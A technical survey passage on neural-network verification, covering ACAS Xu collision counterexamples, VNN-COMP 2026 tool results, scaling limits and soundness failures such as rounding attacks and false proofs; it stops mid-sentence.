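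In an earlier study of this design for horizontal manoeuvres, the retained part of the table took up less memory than the network. That is encouraging, because some boxes are bound to fail. A network's advisory changes wherever two of its scores cross, which need not be at the faces of boxes, where the table's advisory changes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* objects that the retained pieces still offset some of the compression and complicate the design.

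Disagreement with the table is not always harmful, though. The networks vary smoothly between stored states, and Julian and colleagues show an encounter in which the networks alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision that the table did not. To determine which disagreements are dangerous, the analysis has to include the aircraft's motion.

### Working backwards from a collision

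Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also keeps its speed and follows every advisory immediately and exactly. The sensors have no noise. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range.

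Their method builds on Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, who round the network's inputs to a finite grid. A property then holds if it holds at every grid point, and checking that only requires running the network. Bak and Tran apply the rounding to the state of both aircraft and search backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings and the last advisory. At the coarsest setting there were about 1.3 million sets.
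2. For each set, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. With a fixed advisory, a second of flight is a linear map, so this step is exact and has no wrapping effect.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states where they give the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which rules out that collision, or until the aircraft are out of range, which gives a complete path from a valid start to a collision.

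If every search finishes without finding such a path, the system with rounded states is safe. If a search finds one, Bak and Tran replay it without rounding to see whether the aircraft also collide under the original networks. If they don't, the search continues on a finer grid.

The first collision with the original networks was found within about a minute. The most worrying one starts with an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 114. The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path. When the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the system commands a right turn that lasts 54 seconds and turns the ownship almost 90 degrees. The aircraft end up 254 feet apart. A direct calculation from the same starting state shows that they would have passed about 4,260 feet apart without any turn.

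In another case, the aircraft are already on course to pass within 500 feet of each other. The system commands a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still come within 309 feet. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In their motion model, however, a strong left turn begun at the same moment and held would have kept the aircraft at least 6,400 feet apart.

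A third collision, with a much slower intruder, probably stems from how the system measures angles. The intruder's direction runs from −π to π, and both values mean "directly behind". As the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, the network's input jumped from one end of its range to the other, and the advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision.

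Bak and Tran could prove safety only for part of the speed range. Their proof, which took 32 minutes, shows that the rounded system has no collisions when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, both the rounded system and the original networks are unsafe. The proof covers the original networks only if the aircraft also rounds its state before running them. The networks then behave like a lookup table again, but with entries computed as needed instead of stored.

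Random simulation finds some of these failures. In batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal assumptions, Bak and Tran counted an average of 17 collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. Nearly all the simulated collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. The backward search also found a collision with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second, whereas 150 million simulations with changing altitude found none with the ownship flying faster than 343 feet per second.

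Earlier closed-loop studies covered less. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) used forward reachability to try to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions. According to Bak and Tran, forward methods had succeeded only for specific scenarios with small sets of starting states. Another group used 227 hours of processor time to prove safety for a simplified related system, Horizontal CAS, at one fixed speed for each aircraft. At those same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the full-size networks safe in about a minute.

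### Would the table have avoided these collisions?

Bak and Tran ran only the networks, so their study doesn't show whether each collision was an imitation error or a faithful copy of a bad decision in the table. The jump at "directly behind" looks more like an imitation error. Both ends of the angle's range describe the same situation, so dynamic programming should give them the same scores, but nothing forces a network to do so. The cause of the other collisions is harder to guess.

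The table itself was never proved safe. Its scores minimise an expected cost in a model of typical encounters, which allows an occasional collision if avoiding it would require too many needless alerts. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the table led to about as many near collisions as the networks did. Someone with access to the table could settle the question, at least for these cases, by running it from the same starting states. The whole backward search would also work on the table, since the search only needs to look up advisories.

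The collisions are also weak evidence about any aircraft in service, because the networks are an early prototype. The worst cases pair an ownship at around 70 knots with an intruder near the speed of sound, which must be rare. In reality, a small change in either aircraft's path could also turn a collision into a miss. Bak and Tran reply that a safe system should at least be safe under ideal conditions. The simplifications weaken their proofs more than their counterexamples, because a proof for intruders that fly straight doesn't cover intruders that turn.

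(There is also a discrepancy over when the system switches networks. Katz and colleagues give the sixth vertical-separation time as 40 seconds, and Bak and Tran use 50. This could affect the collision at 964 feet per second, where that time counts down, but not the other three described here, where it stays at zero.)

### Why the ten properties did not reveal the problem

Some of the properties concern states in which it is too late to avoid a collision. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second. The strong turn that the system is proven to command moves the ownship sideways by at most about 22 feet in that time, which is too little to prevent a collision. Property 5 applies at distances of 250 to 400 feet, which already count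 as a near mid-air collision.

Most of the properties also cover very little of the input space. Property 3 applies to about one part in 40 million of each network's input box, and property 1 to one part in 5,000. Property 7 covers the whole box, but it applies to a single network and was the only property that Reluplex could not decide at all.

More properties of the same kind would help only up to a point. In the collision from behind, the system repeatedly commands a mild right turn. No single advisory is obviously wrong, so an engineer writing properties would have had no reason to forbid it. The danger comes from 54 consecutive seconds of these advisories combined with the intruder's speed, which a property about one run of one network can't express.

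Such a property also doesn't cover the code around the network. In Julian and colleagues' version, formulas adjust the scores after the network computes them, so a proof about the network's outputs does not establish which advisory the aircraft receives. The jump at "directly behind" also occurs outside the network, before it runs. A verifier could detect the jump if someone thought to specify an extra property, that the advisory is the same at −π and π.

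The 2017 proofs are still useful because they ruled out particular mistakes for every input in a box, and the attempt to prove property 8 exposed a real error. But proving that the aircraft don't collide requires a computation graph that includes the networks, the switching between them and the motion of both aircraft. The 2026 competition has a benchmark of this kind, cersyve, for nine simpler control tasks with two to six state variables. Each of its files combines the controller, the plant model and a safety certificate in one network, and the property covers the whole state space.

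## Where do these verifiers scale poorly, and why?

At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN correctly answered all 12 cersyve instances and 94% of the competition's regular track. Of the 209 instances it missed, 190 came from five benchmarks of image classifiers and none came from the four benchmarks with controllers (ACAS Xu, cersyve, LinearizeNN and LSNC-ReLU). These results don't show that controllers are easy to verify in general, because the ones in the competition have at most six inputs and most of them are tiny.

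### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools took part, up from seven the year before. The organisers ran them all on cloud machines of equal cost, and most teams chose one with a 24 GB graphics card. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, with time limits that usually total at most six hours. A correct answer scores 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and no answer scores zero. There is no bonus for speed.

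To get the final scores, Ladner and colleagues divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. The regular track has 24 benchmarks, so a tool that was best on all of them would score 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
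| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN's 3,164 correct answers are out of 3,373 instances. It had also won the year before, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked it ahead of NeuralSAT. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, put it first as well, with PyRAT second.

Vibecheck, the tool written largely by an AI coding agent, combines mostly known techniques, including bound propagation, slope optimisation and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It performs poorly on much the same benchmarks as α,β-CROWN, which suggests that the limits come from the methods more than from any one program.

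SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool for comparison, tries a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The main difficulty is therefore proving true properties, since most false ones are easy to refute.

### Reading the scores

A score of 100 on a benchmark means that no other tool did better. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on the CIFAR-100 image benchmark by solving 80% of the instances, and 100 on a benchmark of classifiers from certified training by solving 63%. It also scored 100 on a traffic-sign benchmark, where it found 36 counterexamples in 45 instances and completed no proofs.

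The instances are not a random sample of what users might want to verify. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed the images that plain CROWN can already prove, so each tool can handle a larger share of all images than its result suggests. But proposers also choose the networks, perturbation sizes and time limits, and they have little reason to submit a network on which every tool would fail, so the statistics omit problems far beyond what the tools can handle.

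Groups that entered a tool in the competition also proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and seven of those came from the α,β-CROWN team. This doesn't seem to have helped α,β-CROWN much. It came first or joint first on all 17 benchmarks its team didn't propose, and another tool outscored it on three of the seven its team did. Tuning is a more practical concern, because developers supply the settings for their own tools, and a new user with a new network may not find equally good ones. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

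The results also show that parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. It left 77 of 200 instances undecided on the vision-transformer benchmark, whose two networks have about 70,000 parameters each.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness rests on the fact that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark consists of such encodings. In a 3-SAT puzzle, each variable is true or false, each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron can check one clause. For "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the neuron is

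ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃),

which is 1 if the assignment breaks the clause and 0 otherwise. If the network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, it equals 1 exactly when every clause is true.

The inputs of a network can take any value between 0 and 1, so the encoding must also rule out fractions. Two more neurons per variable do this. The expression

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these expressions for all variables. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is then a solution to the puzzle. For v variables and c clauses, the network has one hidden layer with c + 2v neurons.

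A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. True properties are probably harder in one respect, because a counterexample is always a short proof that a property is false, while proving a property true may require a proof that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result and can't be used to tell which networks are hard to verify. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, which have up to 100 variables. Looking at a particular network's unstable neurons helps explain why a verifier fails on it.

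### Unstable neurons and the exponential tree

Suppose forty of the carts share one power supply, and an engineer wants to prove that their commands always add up to less than 141. Each cart has its own position and velocity and its own copy of the original imitator. A single cart's command never exceeds 3, so the true maximum is 120, but CROWN's upper bound is 4 per cart, or 160 in total, which is too high to prove the claim.

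Splitting on the sign of p − v for one cart lowers that cart's bound from 4 to 3 in both parts, and the total by 1. Every path through the tree needs 20 such splits before the bound drops below 141, so the tree has 2²⁰ leaves, about a million. At the 2,250 branches per second that Wang and colleagues measured on a small image classifier, this would take about a quarter of an hour. With eighty carts and a limit of 282, every path needs 39 splits, which would take about 15 years at the same rate.

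An engineer would bound each cart separately, with two parts per cart, and add the results. Neuron splitting doesn't exploit this structure. In a real network the neurons interact, so there may be no such shortcut.

Because the search tree grows exponentially, hardware that is ten times faster allows only about three more splits on every path. Making neurons stable before the search starts helps much more. Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input set as well as the weights. If p is within 0.1 of 0.5 and v is within 0.1 of 0, both of the cart's neurons stay on, and CROWN's bound is exact without any splits. The same effect probably explains much of the VGG-16 result, since some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's neurons stable.

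### The limit for single-neuron relaxations

No relaxation that treats neurons one at a time can prove the bound of 120 directly. The triangle around a ReLU is the smallest convex region that contains its graph between l and u, so the best limit these relaxations can prove for the whole square is 4 per cart.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the tightest bounds that single-neuron relaxations allow for a range of image classifiers. These bounds were not much tighter than those from faster methods, and a large gap remained between the largest perturbations they could prove harmless and the smallest that attacks could exploit.

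Branch-and-bound gets past the barrier by splitting the problem into parts where the triangles are smaller or gone, while cutting planes relate several neurons to each other. With the earlier cut, y₁ + y₂ ≤ p + 1, for each of the forty carts, the verifier can prove the limit of 120 directly instead of splitting the problem into a million parts. But the verifier has to find the cuts, and because the general problem is NP-complete, no fast procedure is likely to find enough of them for every network.

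### Time and memory for a single bound

For large networks, even one bound takes a lot of computation. The work grows as m²n³ for m layers of n neurons, so doubling the depth takes four times as long and doubling the width takes eight times as long. Zhang and colleagues' timings were for networks with a few thousand neurons, while an image classifier can easily have a hundred times as many.

These verifiers can run out of memory before they run out of time. A backward pass from a layer to the input produces one coefficient for every pair of neuron and input. VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs, so a layer of 100,000 neurons would need 15 billion coefficients. At four bytes each, they would take up 60 GB, two and a half times the memory of the competition's largest graphics card.

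A verifier can save memory by processing the neurons in groups, but this takes longer. It can also compute quick interval bounds first, then better ones only for neurons that might be unstable. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on a small patch of the previous layer, so most coefficients are zero in the first steps of the pass and need no storage. In 2026, nnenum's developers reported lower memory use from better handling of such layers.

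Branch-and-bound increases memory use further because every part needs its own pre-activation bounds. For 100,000 neurons, these bounds take 0.8 MB per part, not counting slopes or multipliers, so 10,000 parts take 8 GB. For a controller with 16 hidden neurons, they take 128 bytes per part. Processing tens of thousands of parts at once, as Li and colleagues do, is therefore realistic for small controllers, but a large image classifier would fill the memory with far fewer.

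### Products, softmax and attention

The vision transformers in the competition are small because attention, their main operation, is hard to bound. A transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch with vectors. It scores how much patch i should draw on patch j by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the patch's new representation is a weighted average over all patches.

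Each of these steps loosens the bounds. Both factors in every product depend on the input, so the verifier needs McCormick envelopes, which bound the product with linear functions. If an attention score is the sum of 16 products and each factor has an interval of width 0.5, the gaps between the products and their bounds can add up to 1. Softmax takes the exponential of the score, so an error of 1 in the score changes the exponential by a factor of about 2.7.

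The weights also lead to loose bounds, because they always add up to 1 and a verifier that bounds each weight separately doesn't use this fact. Suppose there are two patches with scores between −1 and 1, so that each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both patches have the value 1, the weighted average is exactly 1, but this verifier can only bound it between 0.24 and 1.76. Linear bounds keep some of the connection between the weights, but not all of it.

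Finally, the attention weights multiply values that also depend on the input, so these products need another round of envelopes. The larger of the two networks has three layers with three attention heads each, and each head compares 16 patches with one another, which gives about 2,300 scores per image.

The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had already simplified the networks. They used few layers and heads, and replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For each instance, a verifier has 100 seconds to decide whether the label stays the same when every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

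| Tool | Claimed proofs out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's result may be a real advance, but it is hard to assess because the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. A tool that always answered "verified" would probably have got the same score. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Its result affects other tools' scores because scoring is relative, and 38.5 of the 56 points α,β-CROWN lost were on this benchmark.

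Curved operations are sometimes easier to handle. The ml4acopf benchmark combines networks with sines, cosines and squares from power-grid equations. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of its 69 instances, compared with 48 for NeuralSAT and 40 for PyRAT.

No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which use the sign function. This function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. When an interval around zero shrinks, a ReLU's relaxation error shrinks with it, but the sign function's possible error stays at 2 until the interval no longer contains zero.

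### Training that ignores the verifier

Kaulen's benchmark of classifiers shows that verification remains difficult even after certified training, which prepares networks for it. He trained six convolutional networks with a method that combines an adversarial loss with one based on interval bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Data and perturbation | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts |
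|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. Run one after another, those queries alone would take 35 days. For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 2/255, the timeouts also make it impossible to tell which network is more robust, because the true share of robust images could be from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide network and from 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard one.

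The networks for the larger perturbation of 8/255 had far fewer timeouts, although a larger input set normally makes more neurons unstable. This is probably because interval bounds over such a large set are only useful if training keeps the network very regular. However, these networks were about 27 percentage points less accurate.

The competition used 60 of these queries, including 18 that had timed out at 1,000 seconds. With about six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

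When a network has not been prepared for verification, the property being checked is often false. The CORA benchmark includes networks from both ordinary and robust training, with a limit of about 30 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 127 of its 180 properties and proved only 25.

Behaviour cloning doesn't make a network easier to verify either, since its loss only measures how well the network matches the expert. But imitating an algorithm has advantages over training an image classifier, because the algorithm can label as many states as needed and may compute a function simple enough for a small network. It is worth training networks of several sizes and verifying the smallest one that imitates the algorithm well enough.

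### Controllers: few inputs, large sets

The benchmarks with controllers look very different from those with images:

| Benchmark | What the network contains | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | controller, planar quadrotor model, Lyapunov function | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| cersyve | controller, plant model, safety certificate | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
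| ACAS Xu | controller | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| LinearizeNN | image generator and controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Vision transformers | image classifier | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classifier | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |

Having few inputs helps because fewer on/off patterns can occur. Each neuron in a single hidden layer divides the input space with a straight cut, and each resulting region has one on/off pattern. With two inputs, n cuts make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. The cart's two neurons make four regions, so all four possible patterns occur. Fifty neurons make at most 1,276 regions with two inputs and about 18 million with six. With fifty or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ patterns (about 10¹⁵) can occur.

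What makes controllers hard is the size of the input set. An image property usually covers small changes to one picture. A stability or safety proof has to cover every state in which the machine might be, so the verifier starts with a large box and many unstable neurons, and cuts the box into pieces. Halving every axis five times gives 32 intervals per axis:

| State variables | Boxes |
|---|---|
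| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | about 1 million |
| 6 | about 1 billion |
| 12 | about 10¹⁸ |

The third row is close to what Zhou and colleagues needed for their planar quadrotor, where the verifier checked 1.1 billion parts in 22 hours. At the same speed, the last row would take more than two million years. A uniform grid gives only a rough estimate, because a real search cuts more finely where the bounds are loose and leaves large boxes elsewhere. Still, the estimate suggests why Li and colleagues relied on simulations instead of a proof for their 3D quadrotor with 12 state variables. Proofs over many time steps must also deal with the wrapping effect.

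Even a tiny network can be hard to verify. LSNC-ReLU has 275 parameters in total, but its properties concern rings around the target, where the Lyapunov function must decrease by a margin that may be small. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true properties. PyRAT and NNV found some of the 12 counterexamples but proved none of the true properties, although PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16, which has half a million times as many parameters.

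The proposers had also replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so that tools that don't support sines and cosines could take part. The proofs hold for that approximation. Extending them to the original equations would require bounding the difference between the two models and showing that the Lyapunov function decreases by enough to offset it.

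### Controllers that see through a camera

A controller with a camera combines the difficulties of both groups. Its input is an image with thousands of pixels, so splitting the inputs is infeasible. It also has to work for every image the camera might record, a much larger set than the small changes to one picture in a robustness property.

The set of possible camera images is also hard to write down. A box that contained all possible pictures of a taxiway would also contain random noise, and no useful property holds for noise. A closed-loop proof also needs a description of which images can occur in each state. For a position sensor, this relationship is a simple formula, but nobody has one for a camera.

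One solution is to replace the camera with a generative network trained to produce images from states. LinearizeNN uses such a network for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The generator takes four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. Its output image goes into the controller, so the two networks form one computation graph with only four inputs, few enough for input splitting.

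The property is that within a given region of states, the network's output y stays close to a linear function of its inputs x:

Ax + b + U_low ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + U_high.

If this holds for every region, an engineer can analyse the closed loop with the linear functions and treat the margins U_low and U_high as a disturbance. Nine of the thirteen tools solved all 60 instances.

However, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. Two latent variables may not capture a shadow, a wet surface or another aircraft, and even in ordinary conditions the real camera may record something outside the generator's range. The engineer could cover the difference by allowing a small change to every pixel of the generated image, but then the problem has thousands of inputs again. Checking the generator against real photographs gives only statistical evidence, so the guarantee for the whole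 system is at best statistical.

The MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed 3D scans of indoor scenes instead of a learned generator. The lowest and highest values of each pixel are computed as the camera moves slightly, and the verifier treats these ranges as a box. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances, which involve networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. But the camera movements are only on the order of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Covering one centimetre of movement along a single axis would take about 500 such boxes, and covering a one-centimetre cube would take about 125 million. The scans also show each room only as it was on the day of the scan.

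### The largest imitators

The largest imitators in the 2026 competition are the ml4acopf networks, which predict solutions to an optimisation problem that power-grid operators use to set generator output. They have up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs. Like imitators of MPC, they may break limits that the optimiser respects, so the verifier checks properties that cap how far their predictions can violate the grid's limits. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the properties, found counterexamples to six and left one undecided.

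Those proofs can handle so many inputs because each covers only small changes in electricity demand around one known case. A proof over all realistic demands would be a far larger problem. The ACAS Xu networks are much smaller, at 13,000 parameters each, and a verifier can cover large parts of their state space because they have only five inputs.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a robot policy learned from human demonstrations. Large policies of this kind process camera images with attention layers, can have billions of parameters, and often output long sequences of actions. There is also no equation for how a cloth folds or a cup slips, so even a verifier that could bound such a network would lack a plant model.

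## Can a "verified" answer be wrong?

A verifier can report "verified" for a false property if rounding errors or a bug make its bounds wrong. Even a correct proof may not guarantee that the real system is safe, because the deployed network may round differently, the plant model may be inaccurate, or the property may leave out the hazard.

### Rounding in the verifier

The proofs behind bound propagation assume exact arithmetic, but computers round real numbers to about 7 significant digits in 32-bit floating point and 16 in 64-bit. If a verifier working in 32 bits computes a lower bound of 0.00000001 on F, the exact bound may be negative.

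The usual remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed range always contains the exact result. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness. However, in the entry that Ladner and colleagues reproduce for 2026, the claim covers only CPU calculations, and PyRAT uses the GPU for larger ReLU networks. According to its entry, α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but the entry includes no claim of floating-point soundness.

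A margin in the property usually makes these errors harmless. For example, the cart's command never exceeds 3 and its limit is 3.5, while 32-bit rounding changes the command by less than a millionth.

External solvers add their own numerical errors, which *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) exploits. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), the attack uses a network whose weights cause numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver, so the verifier misses behaviour the attacker has hidden. The attack did not work on plain bound propagation. α,β-CROWN uses the commercial solver Gurobi for some small networks, so the reliability of a proof depends partly on which method produced it.

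### Rounding in the deployed network

A verifier with perfect arithmetic would still analyse the exact network, while the machine runs a rounded one. Suppose someone adds the term

5 × (1 − (ω + 1 − ω)), with ω = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216,

to the cart imitator's command. In exact arithmetic the term is zero, so the command still never exceeds 3. But the next 32-bit number after ω is ω + 2, and ω + 1 rounds back to ω. On a 32-bit processor the inner bracket is therefore 0, the term is 5, and the command lies between 4 and 8 in every state. A verifier that computes in 64 bits would report that the limit of 3.5 holds.

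Jia and Rinard published a similar attack in 2021. According to Szász and colleagues, it works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Their own attacks can also exploit the order of additions. For example, with ω = 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic, adding 512 ones, then ω, then −ω gives 512. If ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding when it is added, and the result is 0. Interval arithmetic in the first order gives exactly 512, because no step needs rounding, so it misses the 0.

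Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding always gives an interval containing the exact value, and that the interval also contains the value the deployed network computes if the verifier follows the same order of operations. If the hardware may use any order, some sums can fall outside the verifier's interval. Sorting the numbers by size first doesn't solve this, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

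To test existing tools, they hid such sums in a classifier of handwritten digits and used the result as a switch that changes the predictions. The network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly with the switch off and 0.11% with it on. On a graphics card running PyTorch, one of these networks failed when given images one at a time but worked normally in batches of ten, because the batch size changed the order of additions.

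They then ran the verifiers on 100 images. "Missed" means the verifier certified at least some images even though the switch could change their labels.

| Tool (in 64-bit arithmetic) | Zombori's network | Precision switch | Order switch, easy | Order switch, harder | Order switch, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | caught | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed |
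| DeepPoly, DeepZ | caught | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| RefinePoly | missed | missed | caught | caught | missed |

β-CROWN in 32-bit arithmetic had the same weakness in reverse and missed a switch that 64-bit deployment turns on. The hardest order switch did not turn on in any of the eight environments they tried, so missing it is a theoretical failure so far.

These attacks require someone to plant the weights, so they are a real concern for a controller from an untrusted supplier but a small one for a network the engineer trained. Without sabotage, rounding errors matter mainly when the output is very close to the limit.

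Controllers also have an advantage over classifiers that run on graphics cards, because a simple onboard processor can perform the same operations in the same order every time. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is then sound for the deployed network if it reproduces the processor's order of operations, precision and rounding. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error. If the engineer converts the network to a coarser number format before installing it, the converted version is the one to verify.

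### When a tolerance changes the property

Rounding also complicates checking a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs and outputs that violated the specification by a small tolerance. For example, the cart's command never exceeds 3 when p and v are within their limits. But if the check lets p and v go over those limits by 0.0001, it accepts the state p = v = 1.0001, where the command is 3.0003. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed one.

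In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran the network on that input on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output violated the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample counted as correct and could be used to penalise tools that had claimed a proof. If the output was only within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample still got full points, but the result didn't count against other tools. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

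### Networks with hidden counterexamples

*SoundnessBench* can test proofs that no other tool can confirm or refute, because it plants counterexamples in the networks. For half of the instances, its training method picks a point in the input set and trains the network to misclassify that point by a small margin. The other half have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false. For all instances, the method also trains the network to correctly classify the misclassified inputs that attacks find, including those found in the previous 300 rounds of training. The benchmark kept only the counterexamples that much stronger attacks later failed to find, which left 206 in 26 small networks. In the two networks examined more closely, these counterexamples were typically less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, which helps explain why attacks missed them.

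The benchmark exposed false proofs by three tools. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "verified" false properties of networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its average. With neuron splitting, both tools gave wrong answers on all ten instances with planted counterexamples in the two affected networks. The error came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both tools. The library treated the distance from one patch to the next as equal to the width of a patch, and gave no warning when the two differed. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

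The two tools had the same bug, so agreement between them would have been misleading. A cross-check is more informative when the second tool has its own bounding code, as PyRAT does. PyRAT returned no wrong answers in this test.

The third tool, the 2023 version of Marabou, falsely verified all ten tanh-network instances with planted counterexamples and 19 of the 20 vision-transformer ones. It also claimed every proof in the vision-transformer benchmark of that year's competition, and the organisers later found those proofs unsound. Marabou's developers suspected its connection to Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

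No tool made a false claim about the fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, which contain 137 of the 206 counterexamples. That is reassuring for small ReLU controllers, but the benchmark doesn't test the sines and products in plant models. A simple extra check for any graph is to run it on many random inputs and confirm that every intermediate value is within its computed bounds. This check, which the verifier ACT does automatically, can reveal a bug but can't rule one out.

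### Incorrect results in 2026

Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results in the regular track of the 2026 competition:

| Tool | Incorrect, or counterexample missing | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 0 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2,679 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| Agate | 955 | 254 |

The middle column doesn't count only false proofs. It also includes "falsified" answers given without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer, for example, reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples to a file. Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 were on a benchmark of sentence classifiers and eight were on the competition's version of SoundnessBench, but the published totals don't show which of them were false proofs.

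α,β-CROWN's single error was also on SoundnessBench, a benchmark its own team proposed. Five tools, including α,β-CROWN, each proved 14 of the 60 properties there, which suggests that the other 46 are false. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45. Its remaining answer was either a false proof or a counterexample that failed the check.

The table may also miss errors, because the organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They plan to explore using known answers where these exist, such as those for the SAT ReLU puzzles.

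### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier could write down its proof for a small independent program to check. For the cart's limit of 3.5, the proof has two parts, p − v ≥ 0 and p − v ≤ 0. In the first, the proof file would contain the inequality

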